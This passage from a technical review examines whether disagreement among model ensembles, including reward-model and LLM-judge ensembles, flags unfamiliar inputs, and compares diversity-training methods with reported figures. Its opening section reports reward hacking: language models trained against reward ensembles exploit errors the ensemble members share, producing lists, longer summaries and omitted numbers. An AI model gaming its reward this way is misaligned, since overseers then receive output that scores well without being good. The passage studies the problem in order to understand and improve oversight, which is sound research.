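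The differences were larger when Eisenstein and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead of selecting among its answers. This training includes a penalty for moving away from the original language model. With the smallest reward models on dialogue, halving the penalty's weight from 0.05 to 0.025 had these effects on the larger reward model's average score:

| Source of the reward | Penalty weight 0.05 | Penalty weight 0.025 |
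|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | 1.75 | 1.22 |

All three results got worse as the language model moved further from its starting point, but the separately pretrained ensemble lost much less.

### Errors that all members share

Even separate pretraining did not stop reward hacking. About 8 percent of the answers in the dialogue data contained lists, and the share was about the same for preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning with the separately pretrained ensemble, about half of the answers contained lists. Three of the ensemble's five members produced the same result when used alone. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. On the third task, which rewarded accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

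Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way on answers far from the training data. Shared preference data may be part of the reason. In that data, the summaries people preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected, so every member could learn to score longer summaries higher, whatever its pretraining.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement cannot reveal such errors. Suppose member j's score for an answer is wrong by c + uⱼ, where c is an error common to all M members and uⱼ is the member's own independent error. Then

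variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/M

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (M − 1)/M

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores. The common error appears only in the first formula. With five members, a common variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.2, disagreement is 0.16 and the error variance is 1.04. With no common error and an individual variance of 1, disagreement is 0.8 and the error variance is only 0.2. The ensemble that disagrees less is five times worse.

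More elaborate calculations with the same scores would not reveal an error that every member shares. If every member overrates an answer by two points, the scores are the same as if the answer really were two points better. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence about quality, such as a human judgement or a checkable solution.

The cost of common errors can be expressed as an effective number of members. If the members' errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, then

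effective number = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent members whose average would be equally accurate. Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four models.

Their ensembles still helped a little. Five reward models each scored 32 attempts by a small language model at each school mathematics problem. Choosing the attempt with the highest average score found a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than choosing by a single model's score (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). As in the 2023 experiments, penalising disagreement did not reliably improve on the plain average.

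According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), when a model is trained against an ensemble of n unbiased reward models, the bound on its shortfall from the best achievable result shrinks as 1/√n, so quadrupling the ensemble halves the bound. This guarantee fails if members fine-tuned from the same base model share their mistakes.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced one kind of shared leaning to the base model. They trained reward models on two base models, Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. In response to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma-based model ranked words about relationships higher. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Closing it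 took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then a similar gap remained between each of these models and one based on Qwen. The study did not test ensembles, but its results imply that the members of an ensemble built only on Llama would tend to share Llama's leanings.

Ensembles may work better when their members share less of the network. *UMM-RM* (2025) summarises earlier work in which ensembles of low-rank adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads on a shared network.

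Mixing base models may not be enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of four language models from different families and used the average as a reward for solving mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The four models may not all have had the same weakness, because a large rise in one model's score would also raise the average. One of the four was also the model being trained, so it was not an independent judge.

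### Are separately developed language models more independent?

Language models from different companies start from different weights and train on partly different data, so their errors may be more independent than those of fine-tuned copies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, using only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

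Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is 74 percent.

Comparing the models with a random baseline probably exaggerates their similarity, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose that when each model errs, it independently picks the same tempting option 75 percent of the time and each of the other two wrong options 12.5 percent of the time. Two models would then agree on 59 percent of their joint errors, almost exactly the Helm figure. But whatever the cause, checking for disagreement won't catch a wrong answer that the models share.

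Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used all the questions and corrected for accuracy. Their measure, CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own stated probabilities. Chance agreement is the same probability calculated as if each model gave the correct option its average probability and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. With four options and an average probability of 0.8 on the correct one, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 0.65. If the observed agreement is 0.75, κ is 0.28.

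Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty did not explain the trend. Errors in the answer key might contribute to it, since accurate models would agree on the right answer and the key would mark them all wrong.

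CAPA also differs from the measures of disagreement used for ensembles. Two models that always give each of two options a probability of 0.5 make identical predictions, so mutual information, one such measure, is zero. But their observed and chance agreement under CAPA are both 0.5, so κ is also zero, which is the value for independent models.

Some studies of language models as judges use the effective number instead. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 on three language tasks. Replacing some of the most accurate judges with weaker ones improved the panel's accuracy, because the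 strong judges made the same mistakes.

Part of such a correlation can arise because some questions are harder than others. Suppose no judge errs on half the questions, and each judge errs independently with probability 0.5 on the other half. The errors then have a correlation of 0.33 across all questions, and nine judges count as only 2.5 independent ones. All nine would be wrong on about 0.1 percent of questions. The nine real judges were all wrong on 5.1 percent, so they must often have found the same questions very hard or been misled in the same way.

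Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a higher correlation for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. Spiro subtracted the outcome, 1 or 0, from each forecast and correlated these errors across questions. The average correlation between models was 0.77, or 0.78 after removing questions whose answers had probably appeared in the training data.

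This measure doesn't correct for chance or accuracy, and because both errors include the same outcome, they can be highly correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. If half the answers are yes, and two forecasters give unrelated random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, the outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast a variance of 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore not evidence by itself that the models reason alike. Their average errors are better evidence of a common bias, since all three models overestimated the chance of a yes by 7 to 14 percentage points.

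### From benchmark errors to unfamiliar inputs

None of these studies of separately developed models measures disagreement on OOD inputs. Companies train language models on much of the public internet and rarely publish the full training data, so outsiders often can't tell whether a benchmark question is unfamiliar to a model. They also can't infer this from whether the model answers correctly, because it can get familiar questions wrong and unfamiliar ones right.

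Even when their errors are strongly correlated, models can disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Suppose two models give the same answer to 95 percent of familiar questions and 60 percent of unfamiliar ones, and every shared answer to an unfamiliar question is wrong. Flagging each disagreement would catch 40 percent of the unfamiliar questions and 5 percent of the familiar ones, but both models would be wrong on every unfamiliar question it missed. Two models with independent errors might disagree equally often on both kinds of question, in which case their disagreement would not help identify the unfamiliar ones.

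## Can members be trained to disagree on unfamiliar inputs?

Training can make an ensemble's members disagree more, but the extra disagreement often appears on familiar inputs too, and in most tests it has improved OOD detection only modestly. The methods differ mainly in what they reward: disagreement on the training inputs, differences between the members' weights or functions, or disagreement on extra inputs that the designer chooses.

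### Rewarding diversity on the training inputs

The simplest objective needs nothing but the training data:

loss = average member loss − β × diversity

Diversity here is the average member loss minus the loss of the averaged prediction. For the Brier score, this is the variance of the members' probabilities. The training objective is the average member loss minus β times the diversity. When β is 0, the members train independently, as in an ordinary deep ensemble. When β is 1, the average member loss cancels, leaving only the loss of the averaged prediction, so the members train jointly as if they were one network. A negative β discourages diversity.

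In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets, using this measure of diversity and three others. Encouraging diversity raised test accuracy in 73 percent of 86 ensembles of small networks, but lowered it in 61 percent of 134 ensembles of large ones. Discouraging diversity usually did not harm the ensembles of large networks. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks was 71.5 percent accurate with β at 0, 71.1 percent at 0.5 and 70.2 percent at 0.9.

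Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to how many predictions are already confident and correct. Suppose two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.99, so the ensemble's log loss is 0.01. If one member drops to 0.6, diversity rises from 0 to 0.03, but the ensemble's loss rises to 0.23. More diversity can only hurt such predictions, and large networks make many of them. Diversity could help on mistakes, but adding it only there during training would require knowing in advance which test predictions would be wrong. In the experiments, an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which diversity rose. Large regression ensembles could still benefit, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

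Those results concern accuracy, but Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, tested OOD detection. They used ensembles of five ResNet-18s and compared three methods that mainly diversify the members' outputs. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary deep ensemble had an AUROC of 91.1 percent for OOD images similar to the training set and 93.6 percent for dissimilar ones. The three methods scored between 90.0 and 91.2 percent on similar images and between 92.9 and 93.5 percent on dissimilar ones. On CIFAR-100, the best of them beat the ordinary ensemble by 0.6 percentage points on similar images and 1.5 on dissimilar ones.

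Dereka and colleagues propose training members to use different evidence rather than give different answers. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's prediction, and their loss penalizes similarity between members' maps. Two members can then give the same label to every training image while relying on different parts of it. This raised the two CIFAR-10 figures to 92.1 and 94.6 percent. However, members' predictions on familiar images were at least as correlated as in an ordinary ensemble, and the detection scores that the paper describes use average probabilities or average logits, so the improvement needn't come from disagreement.

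### Members that offset one another

Joint training (β = 1) minimises the same loss used to judge the ensemble. But Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* that it gave lower ImageNet accuracy than independent training for all eight architectures they tried. Joint training reduced accuracy from 68.1 to 62.7 percent for five ResNet-18s and from 56.3 to 42.7 percent for five SqueezeNets.

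Their explanation is that members can increase their measured diversity without learning anything different. Suppose the target is 5 and two regression members both predict 5. Add a to one prediction and subtract a from the other. The average is still 5, the average squared error is a², and the diversity is also a². The objective becomes

a² − βa² = (1 − β)a²

If β is below 1, the offsets raise the loss, so training removes them. If β is 1, they don't change the loss, so training can leave them at any size. If β is above 1, larger offsets always lower the loss, so the loss has no minimum. Jeffares and colleagues proved that the same failure occurs when β is above 1 for any loss function that can grow without limit.

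They looked for such offsets, which they call learner collusion, in networks trained on tables of numerical data. When β was 1, subtracting each member's constant offset typically removed about half the diversity. Leaving out some members at random also raised the error sharply, because the remaining offsets no longer cancelled. Both effects were small at most lower values of β.

A constant offset is useless for OOD detection because it adds the same disagreement at every input. The ensemble becomes more diverse, but its disagreement is no better at separating OOD inputs from familiar ones.

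### Different weights, same function

Another approach pushes the members apart during training. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, change the weights wᵢ of member i at each step in proportion to

∇ log p(wᵢ | data) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)

The first term moves the member towards weights with high posterior probability, as ordinary training with weight decay does. The kernel k(wᵢ, wⱼ) = exp(−‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²/h) is close to 1 when two members have similar weights, and h sets the range of the repulsion. The kernel's gradient with respect to wᵢ points from member i towards member j, so subtracting it pushes them apart.

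In the earlier linear example, weight decay brought w₂ to zero in every member. With two members, a standard normal prior on w₂ and h = 1, repulsion keeps their w₂ values at about 0.52 and −0.52. If the data determine w₁ closely, the members still agree at (3, 0), but their predictions at (1, 2) differ by 2.1. The exact posterior for w₂ has a standard deviation of 1, so two members understate the uncertainty. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that the members' distribution converges to the true posterior as the number of members goes to infinity.

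Keeping members' weights apart doesn't guarantee different predictions. Swapping the two hidden units in a network that computes 2 ReLU(x) + 3 ReLU(x − 1) changes its list of weights but not its output. *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) notes that repulsion between weights does not prevent such duplicates, and recommends repulsion between outputs for this reason. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) also lists repulsion between the members' internal features and between their gradients with respect to the input.

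D'Angelo and Fortuin also tried repulsion between functions. Two functions can't be compared at every input, so their kernel compares the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs, and the gradients of those outputs convert the repulsion into weight updates. On a one-dimensional regression problem with two clusters of data, this method gave high uncertainty between the clusters, much like Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, while ordinary deep ensembles and repulsion between weights did not.

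The results on images were less clear. The table gives AUROC in percent for networks trained on FashionMNIST and tested on digits, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN's house numbers. "Entropy" is the entropy of the averaged prediction.

| Method | FashionMNIST: disagreement | FashionMNIST: entropy | CIFAR-10: disagreement | CIFAR-10: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 97.5 | 95.8 | 73.6 | 84.3 |
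| Repulsion between weights | 97.0 | 96.0 | 73.5 | 83.8 |
| Repulsion between functions | 98.0 | 97.1 | 75.8 | 79.1 |
| Different training settings for each member | 98.1 | 96.8 | 74.3 | 78.9 |

Repulsion between functions made disagreement slightly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs on both FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. But on CIFAR-10 it made entropy much worse at this, and the ordinary ensemble's entropy remained the best detector. On FashionMNIST, varying the members' training settings worked about as well as repulsion.

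*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares two penalties on linear heads that share one frozen network. One makes the heads' weights orthogonal, and the other decorrelates their activations. On familiar images, the variance of the heads' predictions was 0.00005 with the first penalty and 0.0093 with the second, compared with 0.022 for a deep ensemble. Heads with orthogonal weights can still make identical predictions because weights matter only where the features vary. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but they give the same output whenever the second feature is zero. On two stronger frozen networks, decorrelating activations raised the AUROC of mutual information on house numbers from 89.2 to 91.2 percent and from 92.2 to 94.6 percent.

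### Disagreement on chosen extra inputs

A more direct method rewards members for disagreeing on inputs outside the training set, which need no labels. Suppose each training input has two features, a and b, which are both 1 in one class and both −1 in the other. A model that uses only a and a model that uses only b fit the training data equally well. On the extra inputs, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the features conflict, so the two models disagree.

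**D-BAT.** Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train a first model in the ordinary way and then a second one with the loss

training loss − α × average over extra inputs of ln[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to the first class, and α sets the strength of the reward. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the models would choose different labels if each drew its label at random from its own prediction.

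If the first model uses feature a, it might give the first class a probability of 0.9 at (1, −1). A second model that also used a would predict 0.9, making the bracket 0.18 and the penalty 1.71. A second model that used b would predict 0.1, making the bracket 0.82 and the penalty 0.20. Both features fit the training data equally well, so the penalty determines which one the second model learns.

Pagliardini and colleagues justify this with a worst-case argument. The true labels of the extra inputs are unknown, but if some function fits both the training data and those labels, the first model's error on the extra inputs is at most its largest possible disagreement there with any function that fits the training data. The second model approximates the function that disagrees most with the first.

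**DivDis.** Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train several heads on a shared network, which also learns, and minimise

training loss + λ₁ × I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ × KL(average prediction, expected label frequencies)

with the terms summed over heads or pairs of heads. The mutual information I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) is not the measure of disagreement used so far. It describes two heads' labels across the whole set of extra inputs, and it is zero when one head's label gives no information about the other's. The last term stops a head from reaching zero by giving every extra input the same label.

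Lee and colleagues chose independence over disagreement because two heads can disagree completely while relying on the same features, if one always outputs the opposite of the other. The next table compares the two criteria in the two-feature example, assuming confident predictions. The head in the last row contradicts the training labels when the features match, so it must be able to recognise the extra inputs by another cue, such as image style.

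| Second model, if the first uses feature a | Conflicting inputs only: labels differ | Conflicting inputs only: mutual information | Conflicting and matching inputs equally: labels differ | Conflicting and matching inputs equally: mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a | 0% | 0.69 | 0% | 0.69 |
| Uses b | 100% | 0.69 | 50% | 0 |
| Outputs the opposite of the first | 100% | 0.69 | 100% | 0.69 |

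When every extra input is conflicting, D-BAT's criterion favours feature b, while DivDis's does not distinguish b from a. When half the extra inputs are matching, DivDis's criterion favours b, while D-BAT's favours the opposite of a. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) confirmed in experiments that the results depend heavily on how often the features conflict in the extra inputs. Neither loss was best in every case the paper tested, which included MNIST-CIFAR, the collages of digits and photographs.

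Lee and colleagues mainly tested whether one of the heads generalises well. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs whose backgrounds usually match the type of bird. When no method used background labels for tuning, DivDis was more than 15 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods on the worst-classified group. In tests where the misleading feature predicted the training label perfectly, DivDis with 4 labels from the new distribution did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128 labels.

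**Maximize Overall Diversity.** Choosing extra inputs requires some idea of what will be unfamiliar. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, instead encourage diversity across all possible inputs. In outline, the objective is

training loss − γ × average variance of the members' predictions over the input space

They tested regression on 38 protein-DNA binding datasets, nine standard tabular datasets and a collection of face photographs. Predictions and calibration improved significantly on OOD examples and did not get worse on familiar ones.

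The choice of γ matters a great deal because the data may set no limit on the variance. In the linear example with weight decay, if two members have w₂ equal to a and −a, the penalty is λa² and the reward is γa² times the average of x₂². If the reward is larger, the spread grows without limit, and if it is smaller, the spread shrinks to zero. The size of the disagreement then reflects these constants instead of evidence. Covering the input space is also harder for images, since pixel values drawn uniformly at random almost always look like static.

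**Scalable Ensemble Diversification.** Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, use difficult training examples in place of extra inputs. Their loss is

training loss + λ × average of αₙ × D-BAT penalty on example n

where αₙ is the ensemble's loss on the example divided by the square of the average loss in its batch. If the batch average is 0.5, an example with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 8 and one with a loss of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.4. Early in training, when average losses are high, all the weights are small, so the members first learn to classify.

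Rubinstein and colleagues trained ensembles of five on ImageNet. In every ensemble, including the "deep ensemble" baseline, each member had its own last two layers on top of a frozen pretrained transformer. D-BAT and DivDis also used ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, as extra inputs. To measure disagreement, they took the highest probability any member gave to each class and added these up over the classes. The sum is 1 if all five members confidently choose the same class and 5 if they confidently choose five different ones. The table gives AUROC in percent.

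| Method and score | Mild corruption | Severe corruption | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, top probability | 61.5 | 83.3 | 95.8 | 90.9 |
| Deep ensemble, top average probability | 61.9 | 83.5 | 95.8 | 91.1 |
| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 56.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 | 58.9 |
| Different training settings, disagreement | 64.3 | 84.9 | 92.6 | 88.9 |
| D-BAT, disagreement | 59.9 | 85.0 | 97.1 | 93.9 |
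| DivDis, disagreement | 60.0 | 85.1 | 96.9 | 93.9 |
| Scalable Ensemble Diversification, disagreement | 68.1 | 89.4 | 97.7 | 94.1 |

Training for disagreement improved the score from nearly useless to good. The gain over a single network's top probability was much smaller, about two points on iNaturalist and three on OpenImages. The baseline ensemble was also unusually weak because its members differed in only two layers.

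The improvement came with lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. The version that did best on iNaturalist and OpenImages classified 82.9 percent of them correctly, compared with 85.5 percent for the deep ensemble. The version that did best on corrupted images classified only 1.0 percent correctly. Its five members gave five different labels to almost every image, familiar or not. Its disagreement score was still slightly lower on familiar images, at 3.98 compared with 4.16 and 4.46 on corrupted ones, which is enough for AUROC, but a user of this version would need a separate network to classify images. Rubinstein and colleagues also chose each version by its results on the OOD test sets, so performance on new kinds of image could be worse.

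### Does the disagreement carry over to other inputs?

A common objection to these methods is that they produce disagreement only on inputs that resemble the chosen ones. The example could include a third feature, c, that also predicts the training label perfectly. If the extra inputs contain conflicts only between a and b, D-BAT produces one member that uses a and one that uses b. At (1, 1, −1), where c conflicts with both a and b, the two members give the same confident answer. Function priors imposed on a chosen region have the same limitation.

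Lee and colleagues accept the restriction as part of the method, because the set of functions that fit the training data is too large to explore, and unlabelled inputs from where the model will be used show which differences between those functions matter. This works well when the shift is known and samples of it exist, but it doesn't help with inputs that nobody expected.

Rubinstein and colleagues report that the choice of extra inputs made little difference to their results. Their table supports this, since ensembles trained with D-BAT and DivDis on artistic renditions also disagreed on nature photographs. However, all of these datasets contain recognisable pictures of objects, and the frozen transformer had already learned features that separate them fairly well. The result is therefore weaker evidence about networks trained from scratch or more unusual inputs.

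The other objection is that forced disagreement may be uninformative. A member could learn to recognise the extra inputs and give them a different label without finding another way to classify the training data. Its disagreement would then reflect the training objective rather than any real ambiguity.

Pagliardini and colleagues reply that a second model has an incentive to find new features. Suppose the first model recognises cranes by one feature, and an extra image shows another animal with that feature. The second model can disagree on that image by using the crane's beak instead. They prove in a simplified setting that their loss promotes the use of different features. The argument depends on the new feature being easier to learn than an exception for the extra inputs.

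Lee and colleagues address this partly with their independence criterion and partly with a second stage of training. In that stage, they obtain labels for the few extra inputs on which the heads differ most and keep the head that gets the most right. In some experiments a single label was enough. A head that had learned nothing useful would usually lose this comparison. An alarm based on disagreement has no such stage, so it cannot separate useful alternatives from arbitrary ones.

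### Methods that need no extra inputs

Randomised prior functions, described earlier, produce disagreement without any list of unfamiliar inputs. Two newer methods also do this, one by giving each classifier a different bias and the other by altering a network after training.

**The conflictual loss.** Fellaji and colleagues assign each member a class of its own. The member assigned class c minimises

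−Σ [ln p(y | x) + λ ln p(c | x)]

over the training examples, where y is the true label of x. They set λ to 0.05, which has the same effect as adding one false example of class c for every twenty real ones. Where the data are informative, the real labels should outweigh this bias. Where they are not, each member should lean towards its own class.

The bias persists on familiar inputs. For an image with an unambiguous label, the loss is lowest when a member gives the true class a probability of 1/1.05, or 0.952, and its own class the remaining 0.048. Ten members with ten different classes then have a mutual information of about 0.10 nats, even though all of them fit perfectly. Mutual information on OOD inputs must exceed this level for them to stand out. The loss includes only training inputs, so it does not determine how much probability members give their own classes on other inputs.

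Fellaji and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary deep ensemble, averaging the results over many network widths and training set sizes. The OOD images were clothing for networks trained on MNIST, house numbers (SVHN) for those trained on CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 photographs for those trained on SVHN.

| Training set | Mutual information, deep ensemble (nats) | Mutual information, conflictual (nats) | AUROC, deep ensemble (%) | AUROC, conflictual (%) |
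|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.014 | 0.245 | 88.3 | 86.2 |
| SVHN | 0.079 | 0.427 | 77.2 | 78.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.102 | 0.507 | 69.1 | 74.2 |

Accuracy hardly changed. Disagreement on familiar images rose at least fivefold on every dataset, but out-of-distribution detection improved clearly only on CIFAR-10 and got worse on MNIST. The new loss also made wider networks disagree more than narrower ones in at least 96 percent of comparisons, the reverse of the usual trend. Fellaji and colleagues designed the loss to correct the effect of training set size and do not explain its effect on width.

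**Perturb-and-Correct.** Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, builds a whole ensemble from one trained network. For each member, the method adds random changes to the weights of a hidden layer and then refits the next layer to undo their effect on a set of calibration inputs, which come from the training data. If h(x) is the hidden layer's original output, h̃(x) its changed output, and W₀ and b₀ the next layer's original weights and biases, the new W and b minimise

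Σ ‖W h̃(x) + b − (W₀ h(x) + b₀)‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖² + λ‖b − b₀‖²

The sum runs over the calibration inputs. The objective's first term keeps the member's internal signals the same as the original network's on those inputs, and the other two keep the correction small. The objective uses no labels or unfamiliar inputs.

A one-unit linear network shows how members can agree on every calibration input but disagree elsewhere. Its hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂, its output equals the hidden unit's value, and every calibration input has the form (t, 0). One random change turns the hidden unit into 1.25x₁ + 0.5x₂, and multiplying by 0.8 restores the original output on every calibration input. Another change gives 0.8x₁ + 1.2x₂, which needs a factor of 1.25. The two corrected networks compute x₁ + 0.4x₂ and x₁ + 1.5x₂, so they disagree whenever x₂ is not zero.

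| Network | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction at (3, 0) | Prediction at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| First member | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Second member | 1 | 3 | 4.0 |

The members disagree at (1, 2) but not at (3, 0), like the separately trained linear models discussed earlier. Quint proves that, in general, the change that remains at an input after the correction is the part that can't be predicted from the changes at the calibration inputs. The members therefore agree on an unfamiliar input if the correction happens to work there too.

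On CIFAR-10, Quint compared the method with a deep ensemble of five networks and with SCOD. SCOD measures how sensitive one trained network's output is to weight changes that the training data barely constrain. The table gives percentages.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, similar OOD images | AUROC, dissimilar OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOD | 95.7 | 89.7 | 92.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.6 | 91.1 | 94.6 |
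| Perturb-and-Correct | 95.6 | 91.6 | 95.1 |

The detection score was the entropy of the averaged prediction, so these figures don't measure disagreement alone. The clearer advantage is faster training. Training the original network took 8,010 seconds, and building the ensemble added at most about 100. Training fifty networks separately would take about 400,500 seconds. Running the members on a new input takes about the same amount of computation in both cases.

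In a test on a pretrained image transformer with the random weight changes held fixed, refitting the next layer raised AUROC on ImageNet from 72.5 to 76.5 percent for OOD images similar to the training images and from 84.4 to 87.9 percent for dissimilar ones. But a score that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images did better without any ensemble, reaching 78.8 and 92.6 percent.

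Quint also trained networks to predict the motion of simulated robots and tested them on random movements. Disagreement rose with distance from the calibration data in the network's hidden features, with rank correlations of 0.90 for one robot and 0.75 for another. In a study of four robots, the ensemble's total uncertainty detected the random movements with an AUROC of at least 98 percent for three of the robots. For the fourth, a humanoid, the AUROC was 34 percent, so the ensemble tended to be more certain about the random movements than about the familiar ones.
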